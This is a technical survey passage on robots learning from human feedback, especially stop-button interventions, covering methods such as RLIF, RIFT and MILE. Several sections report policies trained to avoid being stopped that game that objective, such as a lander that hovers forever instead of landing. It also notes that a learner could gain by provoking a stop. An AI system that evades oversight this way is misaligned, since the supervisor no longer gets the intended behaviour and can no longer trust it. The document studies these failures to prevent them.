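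The researchers tested this in two domains, each with 50 environments that shared one reward. One domain used six-by-six grids, and the other had lava, with reward weights of −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to it and −0.05 for each step. They held out ten environments from teaching and repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. As a baseline, they drew the same number of feedback items uniformly at random across the environments.

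With a single kind of feedback, the algorithm reached zero regret on the held-out environments in the plain grids, whichever kind it used, and near-zero regret in the lava grids. Uniform sampling left some regret in every case. The average number of environments each method used was:

| Feedback | Plain grids, algorithm | Plain grids, uniform | Lava grids, algorithm | Lava grids, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
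| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Uniform sampling visited more environments and still did worse, so visiting many environments isn't enough. The results depended on which environments the teacher used and what feedback it gave in them. In the lava grids, teaching with stops took the most environments, which fits the fact that each stop concerns only the rest of a single run.

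Under uniform sampling in the lava grids, stops nevertheless beat comparisons. The researchers credit the clustering of stops just before lava, but the number of queries may also have played a part. The baseline for each kind of feedback got as many queries as the algorithm used for that kind. If all 40 teaching environments were equally likely to come up, reaching 15.0 of them would take about 19 draws and reaching 7.9 would take about nine. Learners trained on stops would then have had about twice as much feedback as learners trained on comparisons. The result therefore shows that well-timed stops can be useful, but not that a single stop is more informative than a single comparison.

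The mean regret remaining after the stops was 0.188 across all 50 lava environments, which is small compared with the penalty of 8 for one step on lava. Repeating the stops would not have reduced it, because the algorithm had already covered every constraint on its list.

The main obstacle to using the algorithm is that the teacher has to know the true reward to work out which of two routes the owner prefers or when the owner would press stop. Someone who could write down the reward's weights would have little reason to teach them by example. The experiments therefore show how little feedback is enough when a teacher who knows the true reward picks it. This makes the algorithm a useful benchmark for methods that have to work without that knowledge.

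### Choosing by expected information

A learner that doesn't know the reward can average over its beliefs. For each query it could make, it calculates the expected information gain from the previous section, subtracts a cost, and makes the query with the highest result:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q \left( \mathbb{E}_{r,\,c}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r, q)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r', q)\, b(r')}\right] - \lambda\, k(q) \right)$$

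Here $b$ is the learner's current belief about the reward, $r$ is a reward drawn from that belief, and $c$ is the response that a human with reward $r$ would give to query $q$. The query has cost $k(q)$, which $\lambda$ converts into bits. Jeon and colleagues give the formula without the cost term, for choosing between types of feedback, and note that costs such as human time are easy to add. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) uses a similar rule as a baseline, with a scale factor that makes costs comparable with gains.

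A query can specify the house as well as the question. Suppose the learner thinks the two rug owners are equally likely and $\beta = 1$. In the old house, every query is worth zero bits. In the house with the second door, asking the owner to compare the two routes is worth 0.41 bits. Asking whether to stop a plan that takes the new route is worth only 0.02 bits, because either owner would almost certainly let it go ahead.

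If the engineer counts each minute of the owner's time as a deduction of 0.1 bits, a comparison that takes half a minute is still worth 0.36 bits after the deduction. Fitting a real door would take four hours of building work, a deduction of 24 bits. It makes more sense to draw the door on a floor plan and ask about that, though people may answer differently about a drawing than about their own house.

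The formula subtracts the human's uncertainty from the learner's, so a question about two identical routes scores zero, because the owner could only guess. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) says that information gain favours questions where the robot is unsure of the answer but the human can answer easily.

Later work applies the same idea to more parts of the situation. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to decide where a full demonstration should start. *CRED* (2026) selects both the trajectories people compare and the environment in which they compare them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) chooses by the worst-case gain instead of the average, which suits an engineer who doesn't trust the learner's beliefs. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*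 (2021) lets people answer on a nearly continuous scale instead of just picking one of two routes.

In the simulation described earlier, Jeon and colleagues' learner could also choose among four training grids, each with ten start-goal pairs. Its best choice was a demonstration early on and a comparison later.

The experiment compared the average size of the feasible region after the best demonstration with the worst-case size after the best comparison, rather than using information gain directly. This biased the choice towards demonstrations, because a worst case can't be smaller than an average. The learner also couldn't request stops or corrections, so the result doesn't show when those are worth asking for.

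*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* gives a separate argument for the same order. It proves that actively chosen comparisons yield at least as much information when they follow demonstrations as in any other order. The learner can use what it learned from the demonstrations to choose better questions.

### Looking for places where the robot would do badly

Information gain can waste questions on weights that never affect what the robot does. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret instead:

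$$\max_{T} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim b}\left[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right]$$

For each environment $T$, the learner finds the policy with the lowest average regret under its current beliefs. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that lowest average regret is largest. In the old house, one route is best for both rug owners, so the lowest average regret is zero. In the house with the second door, the new route loses 1.5 points on average. The hall route loses nothing with one owner and 1 point with the other, so the lowest average regret is 0.5, and the learner asks for a demonstration in this house.

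If the value is zero for every environment on the list, the learner's average reward already produces the best behaviour in all of them, and the learner can stop asking. The rule also tends to avoid impossible environments, because there is little regret where nobody can do well.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the rule in a maze with three goals and lava, where the learner could move obstacles between rounds. The expert always walked to the nearest goal, so a fixed maze revealed only one. After three designed mazes with two demonstrations each, the learner had found all three goals and most of the lava. Random mazes didn't reveal all the goals, and some had no way through, so the learner learned nothing from the demonstrations in them.

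They also tried a continuous maze and three simulated moving bodies, using 50 demonstrations per method. They then trained a policy on each learned reward in ten new environments with extra walls, altered gravity or altered bodies. A score of 100 matches the expert and 0 matches a random policy:

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
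| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Each score averages only five or ten runs, and no gap between chosen and random environments exceeds two standard errors. The evidence for using several environments instead of one is stronger, especially in the continuous maze and Hopper. In the maze, extra demonstrations in the same environment brought no significant improvement, while the method that kept changing environments improved until it had about 25 demonstrations. But a robot doesn't always need varied environments. In Swimmer, copying the expert scored 130 because the copied behaviour still worked when the physics changed.

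For someone collecting corrections or stops, the easiest lesson to apply is to add some variety to the situations before developing an algorithm to choose them. However, these experiments used only demonstrations, and the benefit for stops could be smaller.

### When the situations choose themselves

Amin and colleagues were among the first to study learning from one person across many tasks. They separate what the person always wants, such as courtesy towards pedestrians, from the known reward for each task, such as parking the car.

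If the learner can set the task, it can find the unknown part by repeated halving. To find out how much the owner dislikes the rug, it offers a known bonus for staying on the rug and checks whether the owner stays there in the demonstration. Each answer halves the range of possible values. If the weight lies between −1 and 1, seven answers narrow it to within 0.01. In the proof, each demonstration shows the owner's choice in every state at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states. A real owner shows one route at a time and would need to give many more demonstrations.

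A deployed robot usually has to take tasks as they come. Amin and colleagues let an adversary choose them. The robot proposes a policy for each task, and the human corrects it only if it loses more than $\varepsilon$ compared with the best one. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, around all the weights that are still possible, and acts on the weights at its centre. Each correction shows that the centre was wrong, so it cuts the ellipsoid through the middle. The learner then fits the smallest new ellipsoid around the half that remains. With $d$ weights, the total number of corrections $M$ is at most

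$$M \leq 2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

For three weights between −1 and 1, suitably scaled features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the upper bound is 101 corrections over the robot's lifetime, however many tasks it faces. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any learner to make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to $d \ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

No correction is redundant under this scheme, because the learner updates after each one and the next must contradict its updated best guess. But a system that retrains once a month can receive the same correction repeatedly until it next retrains. The guarantee also assumes that the human never makes mistakes.

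In a version closer to real overrides, the human takes over from the state where the robot made its mistake. Someone who started the task from the beginning might never reach that state, and so never show what to do there. When outcomes are uncertain, a single run is a noisy sample, so the learner pools a batch of mistakes before each update, which increases the bound by a factor of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

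Amin and colleagues don't discuss stops, but their argument for complete policies extends to them if halting is one of the plans the robot considers. The robot's chosen plan scores at least as well as halting under the weights at the ellipsoid's centre. If the owner presses stop only when halting is better by more than $\varepsilon$, a stop contradicts that ranking, so it also cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, and the same bound limits the number of stops. The bound doesn't limit how much reward the robot loses between stops, because the owner won't stop a mediocre plan that still beats halting.

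## Training a policy to avoid being stopped

An engineer can penalise the robot for whatever led to an intervention instead of inferring a reward from the intervention. This requires no choice set, grounding or list of features the owner might care about. But the robot gets no penalty for a mediocre plan that the owner doesn't stop, so it may settle on behaviour that the owner doesn't want but won't stop.

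### Early uses of stops in training

The approach began as a way to keep learning agents safe. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person spend four hours overseeing an agent as it learned to play Atari games and blocking its catastrophic actions. To save human labour, they trained a second model to imitate the person's decisions about when to intervene. When the catastrophes were simple, the scheme prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. Saunders and colleagues estimated that more challenging environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour.

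*Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) uses stops to save training time. The learner also receives the true reward, so the stops don't have to define the task. A supervisor halts any run that leaves the states a sensible expert would visit, and the learner gets no reward for the rest of that run, so it soon learns to avoid exploring outside those states.

The cost is that the supervisor may exclude a state that a good policy needs. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and a run has $H$ steps, the best policy within the permitted states $\hat{S}$ falls short of the expert by at most

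$$H \sum_{s \notin \hat{S}} h(s)$$

where $h(s)$ is the probability that the expert visits state $s$ at least once in a run. If a run has 100 steps and these probabilities add up to 0.02 over all the excluded states, the loss is at most 2 points. Excluding states that the expert never visits costs nothing.

### Three signals in one override

Suppose the robot heads for the chair, and when it is one tile away, the owner grabs the remote control and jerks the robot backwards. By stepping in, the owner shows that something about the run was unacceptable. The timing suggests that the problem was in the last few steps or just ahead. The jerk backwards is one way out of the situation, though not necessarily a good one.

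The best-known methods for learning from overrides mainly use the last of these signals. They descend from *DAgger*, a 2011 method that supplies what ordinary demonstrations lack, which is examples of recovering from mistakes. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) explain in *RLIF* that without such examples one small error leads to others, so the total loss can grow with the square of the length of the run. DAgger runs the robot's own policy, asks an expert what they would have done in each state it reached, and retrains on the answers. The loss then grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

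Labelling every state is awkward when a robot is moving, so a variant called HG-DAgger lets the human take over and trains on the actions from the takeover. The human's timing determines which states enter the training data, but the method otherwise ignores the decision to step in, as well as the time the human spent watching without intervening. In the example, the robot would learn to jerk backwards when it is one tile from a chair, but not to avoid getting that close.

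Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, trace this criticism to Spencer and colleagues, who in 2020 proposed treating both an intervention and its absence as feedback. The 2020 method also uses the human's actions, and combines these signals in a training objective designed for the purpose.

### Learning from the decision to step in

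In RLIF, Luo and colleagues assign a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, then train the policy with standard reinforcement learning. If the human acts for a few steps before returning control, the training data includes those steps too.

Because reinforcement learning counts future rewards, the penalty also affects the decisions that led up to the intervention. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 20 steps away counts for 82% of its value. This gives the robot an incentive to choose a different route well before it reaches the chair.

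RLIF relies on people being better at spotting mistakes than at fixing them. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated humans who used one policy to drive and a separate value function to judge the robot. The simulated human usually intervened when, by that value function, their own action would have been better than the robot's by more than a margin $\delta$. For comparison, the researchers also tried random interventions. A score of 100 matches a reference expert:

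| Task | Skill of the simulated human | RLIF, interventions based on judgement | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Rotating a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The policy could far outperform the human who supervised it, and RLIF's advantage was largest when that human was least skilled. But the value function used to decide when to intervene could be much better than the human's control of the task. When the researchers made the value function worse, the learned policy got worse too. The experiment therefore supports learning from an operator who performs the task badly only if they judge well when to intervene.

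Random interventions carry no information about the task, so something else must explain the good hopper scores in runs that used them. Part of those scores probably came from data the researchers loaded before training began.

Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Write $V^*$, $V^{\text{ref}}$ and $V^{\text{exp}}$ for the true value of the best policy, the policy behind the human's judgement and the human's own policy:

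$$\text{shortfall} \leq \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how often the robot's actions differ from those of the other two policies. The equivalent limit for DAgger has only $V^* - V^{\text{exp}}$ in place of the minimum, so good judgement can improve RLIF's guarantee but not DAgger's. A better guarantee doesn't always lead to a better result, since a version of HG-DAgger with random interventions scored 113 with the most skilled simulated human on the walker, slightly above RLIF.

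The last term bounds the loss that the human's tolerance can cause. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it equals $100\,\delta\,\epsilon$, so a human who overlooks faults of 0.1 points a step could end up accepting a loss of as much as 10 points over a run.

### The policies that nobody stops

Pronovost and colleagues describe geometrically what is left undecided when a robot only avoids interventions. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of its time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. These shares make up the policy's *visitation pattern*, and its expected total reward depends on them linearly:

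$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The possible patterns form a solid with flat sides, usually in many dimensions. The sides are flat because the only restrictions are linear. No share can be negative, and the robot can act in a state only as often as it arrives there.

Now let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the human stops the robot when it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The rate of stops is $\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$, which is also linear, so it is lowest on a *face* of the solid. The face may be a single corner, an edge or a flat side, or the whole solid if every policy is stopped at the same rate. If some policy avoids all stops, the face contains every pattern that spends no time on actions the human might stop. All points on the face are equally good for a learner that only avoids stops.

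Suppose the cleaning robot can take the wall route (which scores 6 for the owner), take the detour behind the chair (2), take the direct route (−5) or stand idle (0), and can mix these options in any proportions. If each option includes a move that the others don't, the possible patterns form a tetrahedron with one option at each corner.

Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative stops are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. The smaller the difference, the more informative the stops:

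| What the owner stops | What the robot can still do freely | Face | Largest difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the wall route | Wall route | Corner | 0 |
| The direct route and standing idle | Wall route, detour | Edge | 4 |
| Only the direct route | Wall route, detour, standing idle | Triangle | 6 |
| Only the detour | Wall route, standing idle, direct route | Triangle | 11 |
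| Nothing | All four | Whole tetrahedron | 11 |

The first row is one extreme, in which the human stops every non-optimal action. Only optimal policies remain on the face, so a robot that learns to avoid stops also learns to do the task optimally. RLIF needs no other information in this case.

At the other extreme, the human stops a single bad action. If that action is the direct route, the robot can still stand idle forever. If it is the detour, the largest difference is the same as with no stops, because the best and worst options both remain.

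A single forbidden action matters even less in a larger house. If the house has 20 tiles, all reachable, and four moves on each, the solid of possible patterns has 60 dimensions. Forbidding one move on one tile normally leaves a 59-dimensional face. If each tile has exactly one best move and the owner stops all the others, the face shrinks to a point.

### The lander that never lands

Pronovost and colleagues tested RLIF, which trains a policy to avoid interventions, in Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. They recorded how an expert policy flies and used this to write simple stopping rules. One rule stops the lander when its vertical speed leaves the range the expert uses. A craft can satisfy such rules indefinitely by staying away from the ground, and the RLIF policies did this instead of landing. They also behaved differently from one training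 run to the next, as one would expect when the objective doesn't distinguish between policies that avoid interventions.

A more demanding supervisor might still let the lander hover. In their main experiments, Pronovost and colleagues used a simulated supervisor who stops any action that is worse than the best available one by more than a threshold $B$:

$$\phi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a) > B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

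Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\pi^*(s)$ is the best action. The researchers used thresholds of 5, 3 and 1.

Suppose a future landing is worth 200 points, the score that counts as success in this simulation. At a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the landing by one step lowers its value by about 2 points, ignoring fuel. A supervisor with a threshold of 1 would stop a hovering lander, but a supervisor with a threshold of 3 or 5 would never object to another step of hovering, so the lander could hover forever.

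### Keeping the old policy as a second source

Most robots that people supervise can already do part of the job. An engineer may have trained them on demonstrations or in a simulator, or programmed them by hand. The RLIF policies in the lander experiments also started from such a *prior policy*, but they lost what it had learned because the new objective did nothing to preserve it.

Pronovost and colleagues add that reason in *residual intervention fine-tuning*, or RIFT. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

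$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big( -\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big] \Big)\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the prior policy. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities depart from the old ones, and $\omega$ sets the price of departing. With $\omega = 0$, only RLIF's objective remains.

For a single decision, this has a simple solution:

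$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}$$

Suppose the cleaning robot's old policy takes the wall route 40 per cent of the time, the detour 20 per cent and the direct route 30 per cent, and stands idle 10 per cent. The owner stops only the direct route. After training with $\omega = 0.2$, the robot very rarely takes the direct route and takes the wall route 57 per cent of the time. Its average score rises from 1.3 to about 4.0. The robot learns from the stops that the direct route is bad, and its preference for the wall route over standing idle comes from the old policy. With RLIF's objective, the average score could be anywhere between 0 and 6.

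Over a longer run, a method called residual Q-learning adjusts each action for the penalties likely to follow it. It uses the prior policy without needing the reward function behind it, so it also works with a policy learned by copying demonstrations.

Penalising stops doesn't always bring the robot closer to good behaviour. Pronovost and colleagues derive a condition under which a small penalty does so:

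$$\sum_{s,a} \phi(s,a)\,\big(\mu^{\text{robot}}(s,a) - \mu^{\text{expert}}(s,a)\big) > 0$$

A small penalty for being stopped helps only if, on balance, the stops fall on actions that the robot takes more often than the expert does. Stopping the robot beside the chair qualifies if an expert would never go there. If every action is equally likely to draw a stop, the sum is zero, because the robot's and the expert's action probabilities each add up to one, and a small penalty makes no difference. If the owner always halts the robot just before it docks, the sum is negative, and the robot then learns the wrong thing from the penalty.

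### How well the prior fills the gap

Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with RLIF's objective in Lunar Lander, using prior policies of different quality and all three thresholds. Keeping the prior improved the success rate in every case, and it helped most when the threshold was high and the stops were least informative. The best value of $\omega$ also rose as the stops became less informative, though values within a factor of ten of it usually did nearly as well. Tests with a simulated two-legged walker and a running robot called Half Cheetah gave similar results. In Half Cheetah, the RLIF policy bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

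The researchers chose the three thresholds based on how well RLIF performed at each, so RLIF's weakness at the high threshold is partly a result of that choice. RIFT's success at the high threshold is more informative.

Supervisors also react late, stop good runs and miss bad ones. Pronovost and colleagues simulated each fault separately:

| Fault in the stops | RLIF success rate | RIFT success rate |
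|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 64 steps late | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Needless stop in 80% of good runs | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Needless stop in 99% of good runs | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 80% chance of missing a stop at each bad step | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 99% chance of missing a stop at each bad step | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Many of the RLIF figures have margins of error of around 0.2, so small differences between its rows mean little, but the collapse when stops came 32 or more steps late is much larger than those margins.

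Missed stops do less damage than needless ones. Missing 80 per cent of the needed stops has the same effect on average as cutting the penalty from 1 to 0.2. A needless stop ends the run, so the learner never sees what would have come next. Even a low rate of needless stops can end most runs early. If a good run takes 200 steps, a 1.1 per cent chance of a needless stop at each step interrupts nine runs in ten.

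In the cleaning robot example, the prior limits the effect of mistaken stops. Suppose the owner also stops the robot by mistake on one in ten runs along the wall route. A learner that only minimises stops would then have to abandon that route altogether, because the owner never stops the robot when it takes the detour or stands idle. With the same prior and $\omega = 0.2$ as before, RIFT reduces its use of the wall route only from 57 to 45 per cent.

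In the lander, the prior also changed what the policy did to avoid being stopped. Pronovost and colleagues tried a supervisor who objected to descent speeds that the expert used. The RIFT policy learned to descend more slowly than either the expert or its own prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. The RLIF policy again avoided the ground. When the stopping rule covered only horizontal movement, RIFT sometimes crashed, because the rule gave no information about how fast to descend.

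### When the prior adds nothing

Pronovost and colleagues also constructed a case in which RIFT should fail. They trained a prior policy from scratch on only the intervention penalty until it succeeded about half the time, a rate similar to that of one of the priors that had worked well. Fine-tuning it with RIFT was not meaningfully better than using RLIF. Both the old and new policies had learned from the same signal, so neither had further information about which policies on the face were good.

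To judge whether a prior will help, an engineer therefore has to consider where its success came from as well as its success rate. A randomly initialised prior made the result worse than having none, because the robot was penalised for departing from meaningless behaviour. With $\omega = 100$, the policy stayed so close to its prior that it didn't improve.

In all of these experiments, the expert was a policy trained on the true reward. The researchers made the ordinary priors from the same expert's demonstrations, so the priors and the stops reflected the same goal. A real owner may disagree with whoever trained the robot at the factory. If the factory policy treats carpet as harmless and the owner seldom bothers to stop the robot for crossing it, RIFT will tend to preserve the factory's preference.

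The amount of supervision is another obstacle. The published settings for Lunar Lander use 2.5 million training steps. At ten steps a second, a person would have to watch for about 69 hours.

### What happens after the button press

The training code also has to specify whether to treat a stop as the end of the run, after which no more reward is possible, or as a break in the recording of a run that would have continued. Suppose a stop carries a 1-point penalty and the learner estimates that the rest of the run is worth 50 points. Ignoring discounting, a stop reduces the expected total by 51 points if the code treats it as the end of the run, but by only 1 point if the code treats it as a break in the recording.

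Pronovost and colleagues recommend the second option. When they removed the penalty for stops but still treated each stop as a real ending, the policy learned to avoid stops anyway and its success rate collapsed. The loss of future reward acted as a penalty much larger than the one they had meant to set. Ainsworth and colleagues intend the ending to be the penalty, which works because no step has a negative reward. If the rest of the run had a negative value, the learner could gain by provoking a stop.

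### Modelling the decision to intervene

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to use all three signals in an override, and the silences as well. In their model, the human has in mind an action $a$ that they would take themselves and a prediction of what the robot will do. They intervene with probability

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s, a) = \Phi\Big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat{\pi}}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - c\Big)$$

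Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the human's mental model of the robot, $c$ is the effort of stepping in, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Someone is more likely to intervene when a robot arm swings towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one, because they expect a worse outcome.

The model can be used to calculate how much evidence silence provides. If the human's action would be 2 points better than the robot's and the effort of intervening is 1, the human intervenes 84 per cent of the time. If the two actions are equally good, the human intervenes 16 per cent of the time. One step of silence is therefore about five times as likely when the robot is doing well as when it is doing badly. If the effort rises to 3, perhaps because the human is upstairs, the probability of silence is 84 per cent when the robot is doing badly and 99.9 per cent when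 it is doing well, so silence provides little evidence.

Korkmaz and Bıyık can train the robot without knowing the values $Q$. They assume that the human chooses actions by the exponential rule, so the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in the logarithms of their probabilities. One neural network represents the policy the human would follow, and another represents what the human expects the robot to do. They train the two networks together to predict when the human intervened, and also train the first to predict what the human did. The robot then uses the first network as its policy.

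Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with RLIF, HG-DAgger and other methods on four simulated tasks. After 15 supervised episodes, MILE matched or beat the others on every task. The other methods trained until they had collected the same number of interventions. However, the simulated humans decided when to intervene according to MILE's own model, which gave it an advantage that real people might not.

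### Results on real robots

Korkmaz and Bıyık report that MILE learned its task on a real robot arm after four rounds of training with 12 intervention trajectories in total. Luo and colleagues had a human operator supervise RLIF on two tasks. After six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation, the arm fitted a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres every time. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth with 95 per cent success. These results show that avoiding interventions can be enough to learn a task in practice, at least when an attentive operator wants one clear outcome. They don't show what the arm would learn from an operator who intervened only to prevent damage and let it hold the peg in the air.

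Researchers have also tried to reduce the work of deciding when to step in. ThriftyDAgger has the robot request help when a state looks unfamiliar or risky. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, 2025) reports a 40 per cent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the amount of human takeover needed and in learning efficiency. *UniIntervene++* describes a learned agent that chooses when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, while a human can still take over for safety.

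If the robot or a second model triggers an intervention, the intervention's timing is no longer direct evidence of what a person finds unacceptable. Engineers who want to penalise interventions therefore have to log what or who triggered each one. Otherwise the robot may learn to avoid situations that the second model flags as unfamiliar, even if the owner does not object to them.

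## Allowing for when and how people step in

Even when a person triggers an intervention, its timing depends on more than what they find unacceptable. The methods so far mostly assume that people step in when the reward justifies it, apart from random error. Real supervisors wait to see whether things improve and react late, and they may watch a good robot differently from a bad one.

### Waiting until the robot gets stuck

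*Q-OIL* tests whether people react to single bad actions, as the simulated humans in the RLIF experiments usually did. Its eight participants supervised 24 training runs, about 2,000 trajectories in all. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to score the robot's actions. The robot's current action scored about as well when people took over as when they didn't, but before a takeover, the estimated value of the robot's situation had usually levelled off or fallen.

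The comparison of single actions is weaker evidence than it looks. These tasks give a reward only on success, so with a discount factor of 0.99, an action that wastes one step lowers the value by only 1 per cent, and few single actions look bad on that scale.

The researchers turned the pattern into a model of when people intervene:

$$P(\text{intervene at } t) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{stalled}} & \text{if } V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta \\ p_{\text{moving}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

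Here $V^*(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the reference policy, $k$ is how many steps the person looks back, and $\delta$ is the least progress they will tolerate. The model is *non-Markovian*, meaning its prediction depends on the history as well as the current state and action.

This matters for a policy that learns to avoid interventions. Suppose the cleaning robot keeps pausing in a doorway and the owner takes over after the twentieth pause. The owner didn't mind the first pause, which was the same action in the same place. If the robot's state records only its position, the robot can't learn that the length of the delay was the problem. An engineer can fix this by including in the state the number of steps since the robot last made progress. People who watch for progress may also allow less idling than simulated supervisors do, since someone waiting for the lander to land would lose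 patience if it hovered.

The researchers tested three rules on human data that they had kept out of the fitting:

| Rule for predicting an intervention | Predictions that were right | Interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the rate people intervened | 8% | 8% |
| The robot's current action is poor | 11% | 45% |
| The robot's recent progress is poor | 18% | 61% |

The progress rule did best, but these figures imply that it flagged about 29 per cent of all steps and that about four-fifths of those flags were wrong. It can help simulate a typical supervisor, but it is a poor guide to why somebody intervened at a particular moment. According to the study's protocol, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the result partly reflects that instruction.

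The choice of human model can change which learning method looks best. Researchers ranked six methods by final success after four people supervised them on two simulated tasks. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress rule produced the same ranking, but those that intervened at random or reacted to single actions did not. RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available with real people, although a human operator had trained a real arm with it in the earlier study. One other method also failed, so the order of the bottom two may be due to chance.

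People's behaviour after taking over was uneven too. In 83 per cent of takeovers the robot approached its goal more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30 per cent it ended up further away. The *Q-OIL* method uses such actions as soft guidance, giving the robot a small bonus for them. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass that bonus back to the steps before the takeover, which would reward the robot for getting stuck. To prevent this, the method keeps a second value estimate without the bonus and uses it to evaluate what comes next.

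### What a late stop gets blamed on

People also need time to react. Suppose the dock now stands two bare tiles beyond the chair. The robot's route crosses three carpet tiles, passes near the person for two steps, then crosses the bare tiles to the dock. The owner objects to the robot passing so close, but by the time they find the button, the robot has reached the second bare tile and only has to dock.

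Under the halt-or-carry-on model, where standing still earns nothing, the learner infers that $w_{\text{goal}} \leq 0$, so it treats an objection to the chair as an objection to the dock. The owner actually values docking at 6 and, at $\beta = 1$, would choose to stop the robot at that moment with a probability of only 0.2 per cent.

A policy that learns to avoid stops runs into a similar problem. The penalty lands on the last bare tile, which the wall route might also cross. If it does, and the state records only the robot's position, the policy learns that the tile is equally bad whichever way the robot reached it, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the wall route. In the previous section's simulated delay test, a lander trained only to avoid stops almost never landed when the stops came 32 steps late.

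An engineer who knows how long the owner usually takes can spread the blame over earlier steps. If $p(d)$ is the probability of a delay of $d$ steps, then

$$P(\text{decided at } t-d \mid \text{stopped at } t) \propto p(d)\, h(t-d)$$

where $h(t-d)$ is the probability, under the reward being considered, that the owner would first decide to stop the robot at that step. Suppose the delay is one step 20 per cent of the time, two steps 50 per cent and three steps 30 per cent, and the learner starts with no view about which step was to blame. A stop after the seventh step then puts 80 per cent of the blame on the two steps near the person and 20 per cent on the first bare tile. If the robot later crosses that tile on the wall route and the watching owner doesn't object, the learner can shift the remaining blame to the chair.

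Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, consider longer and more variable delays. They assume that an expert has a private cost $c^*$ for each action and steps in when the total over the last $w$ steps exceeds a threshold:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i, a_i) > \alpha$$

The threshold $\alpha$ is low for an attentive expert and high for a distracted one. If a robot drifts off course at a cost of 0.2 per step, an expert with a threshold of 1 takes over after six steps, and one with a threshold of 3 takes over after sixteen. The later takeover shows only how to recover from a large error.

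When Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for late takeovers by marking all 30 preceding steps as bad, the method performed poorly, probably because many of those steps were harmless. They instead ask the expert to rate how late each takeover was, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or could no longer be avoided. The learner then compares stretches of behaviour. It infers that a stretch that made a distracted expert step in was worse than one that an equally or more attentive expert allowed. The reverse comparison would be unreliable, because a distracted expert may allow something worse than what an attentive expert interrupts. From many such comparisons, the learner estimates how bad each action is, and it trains the policy to copy the expert's actions and avoid bad ones of its own.

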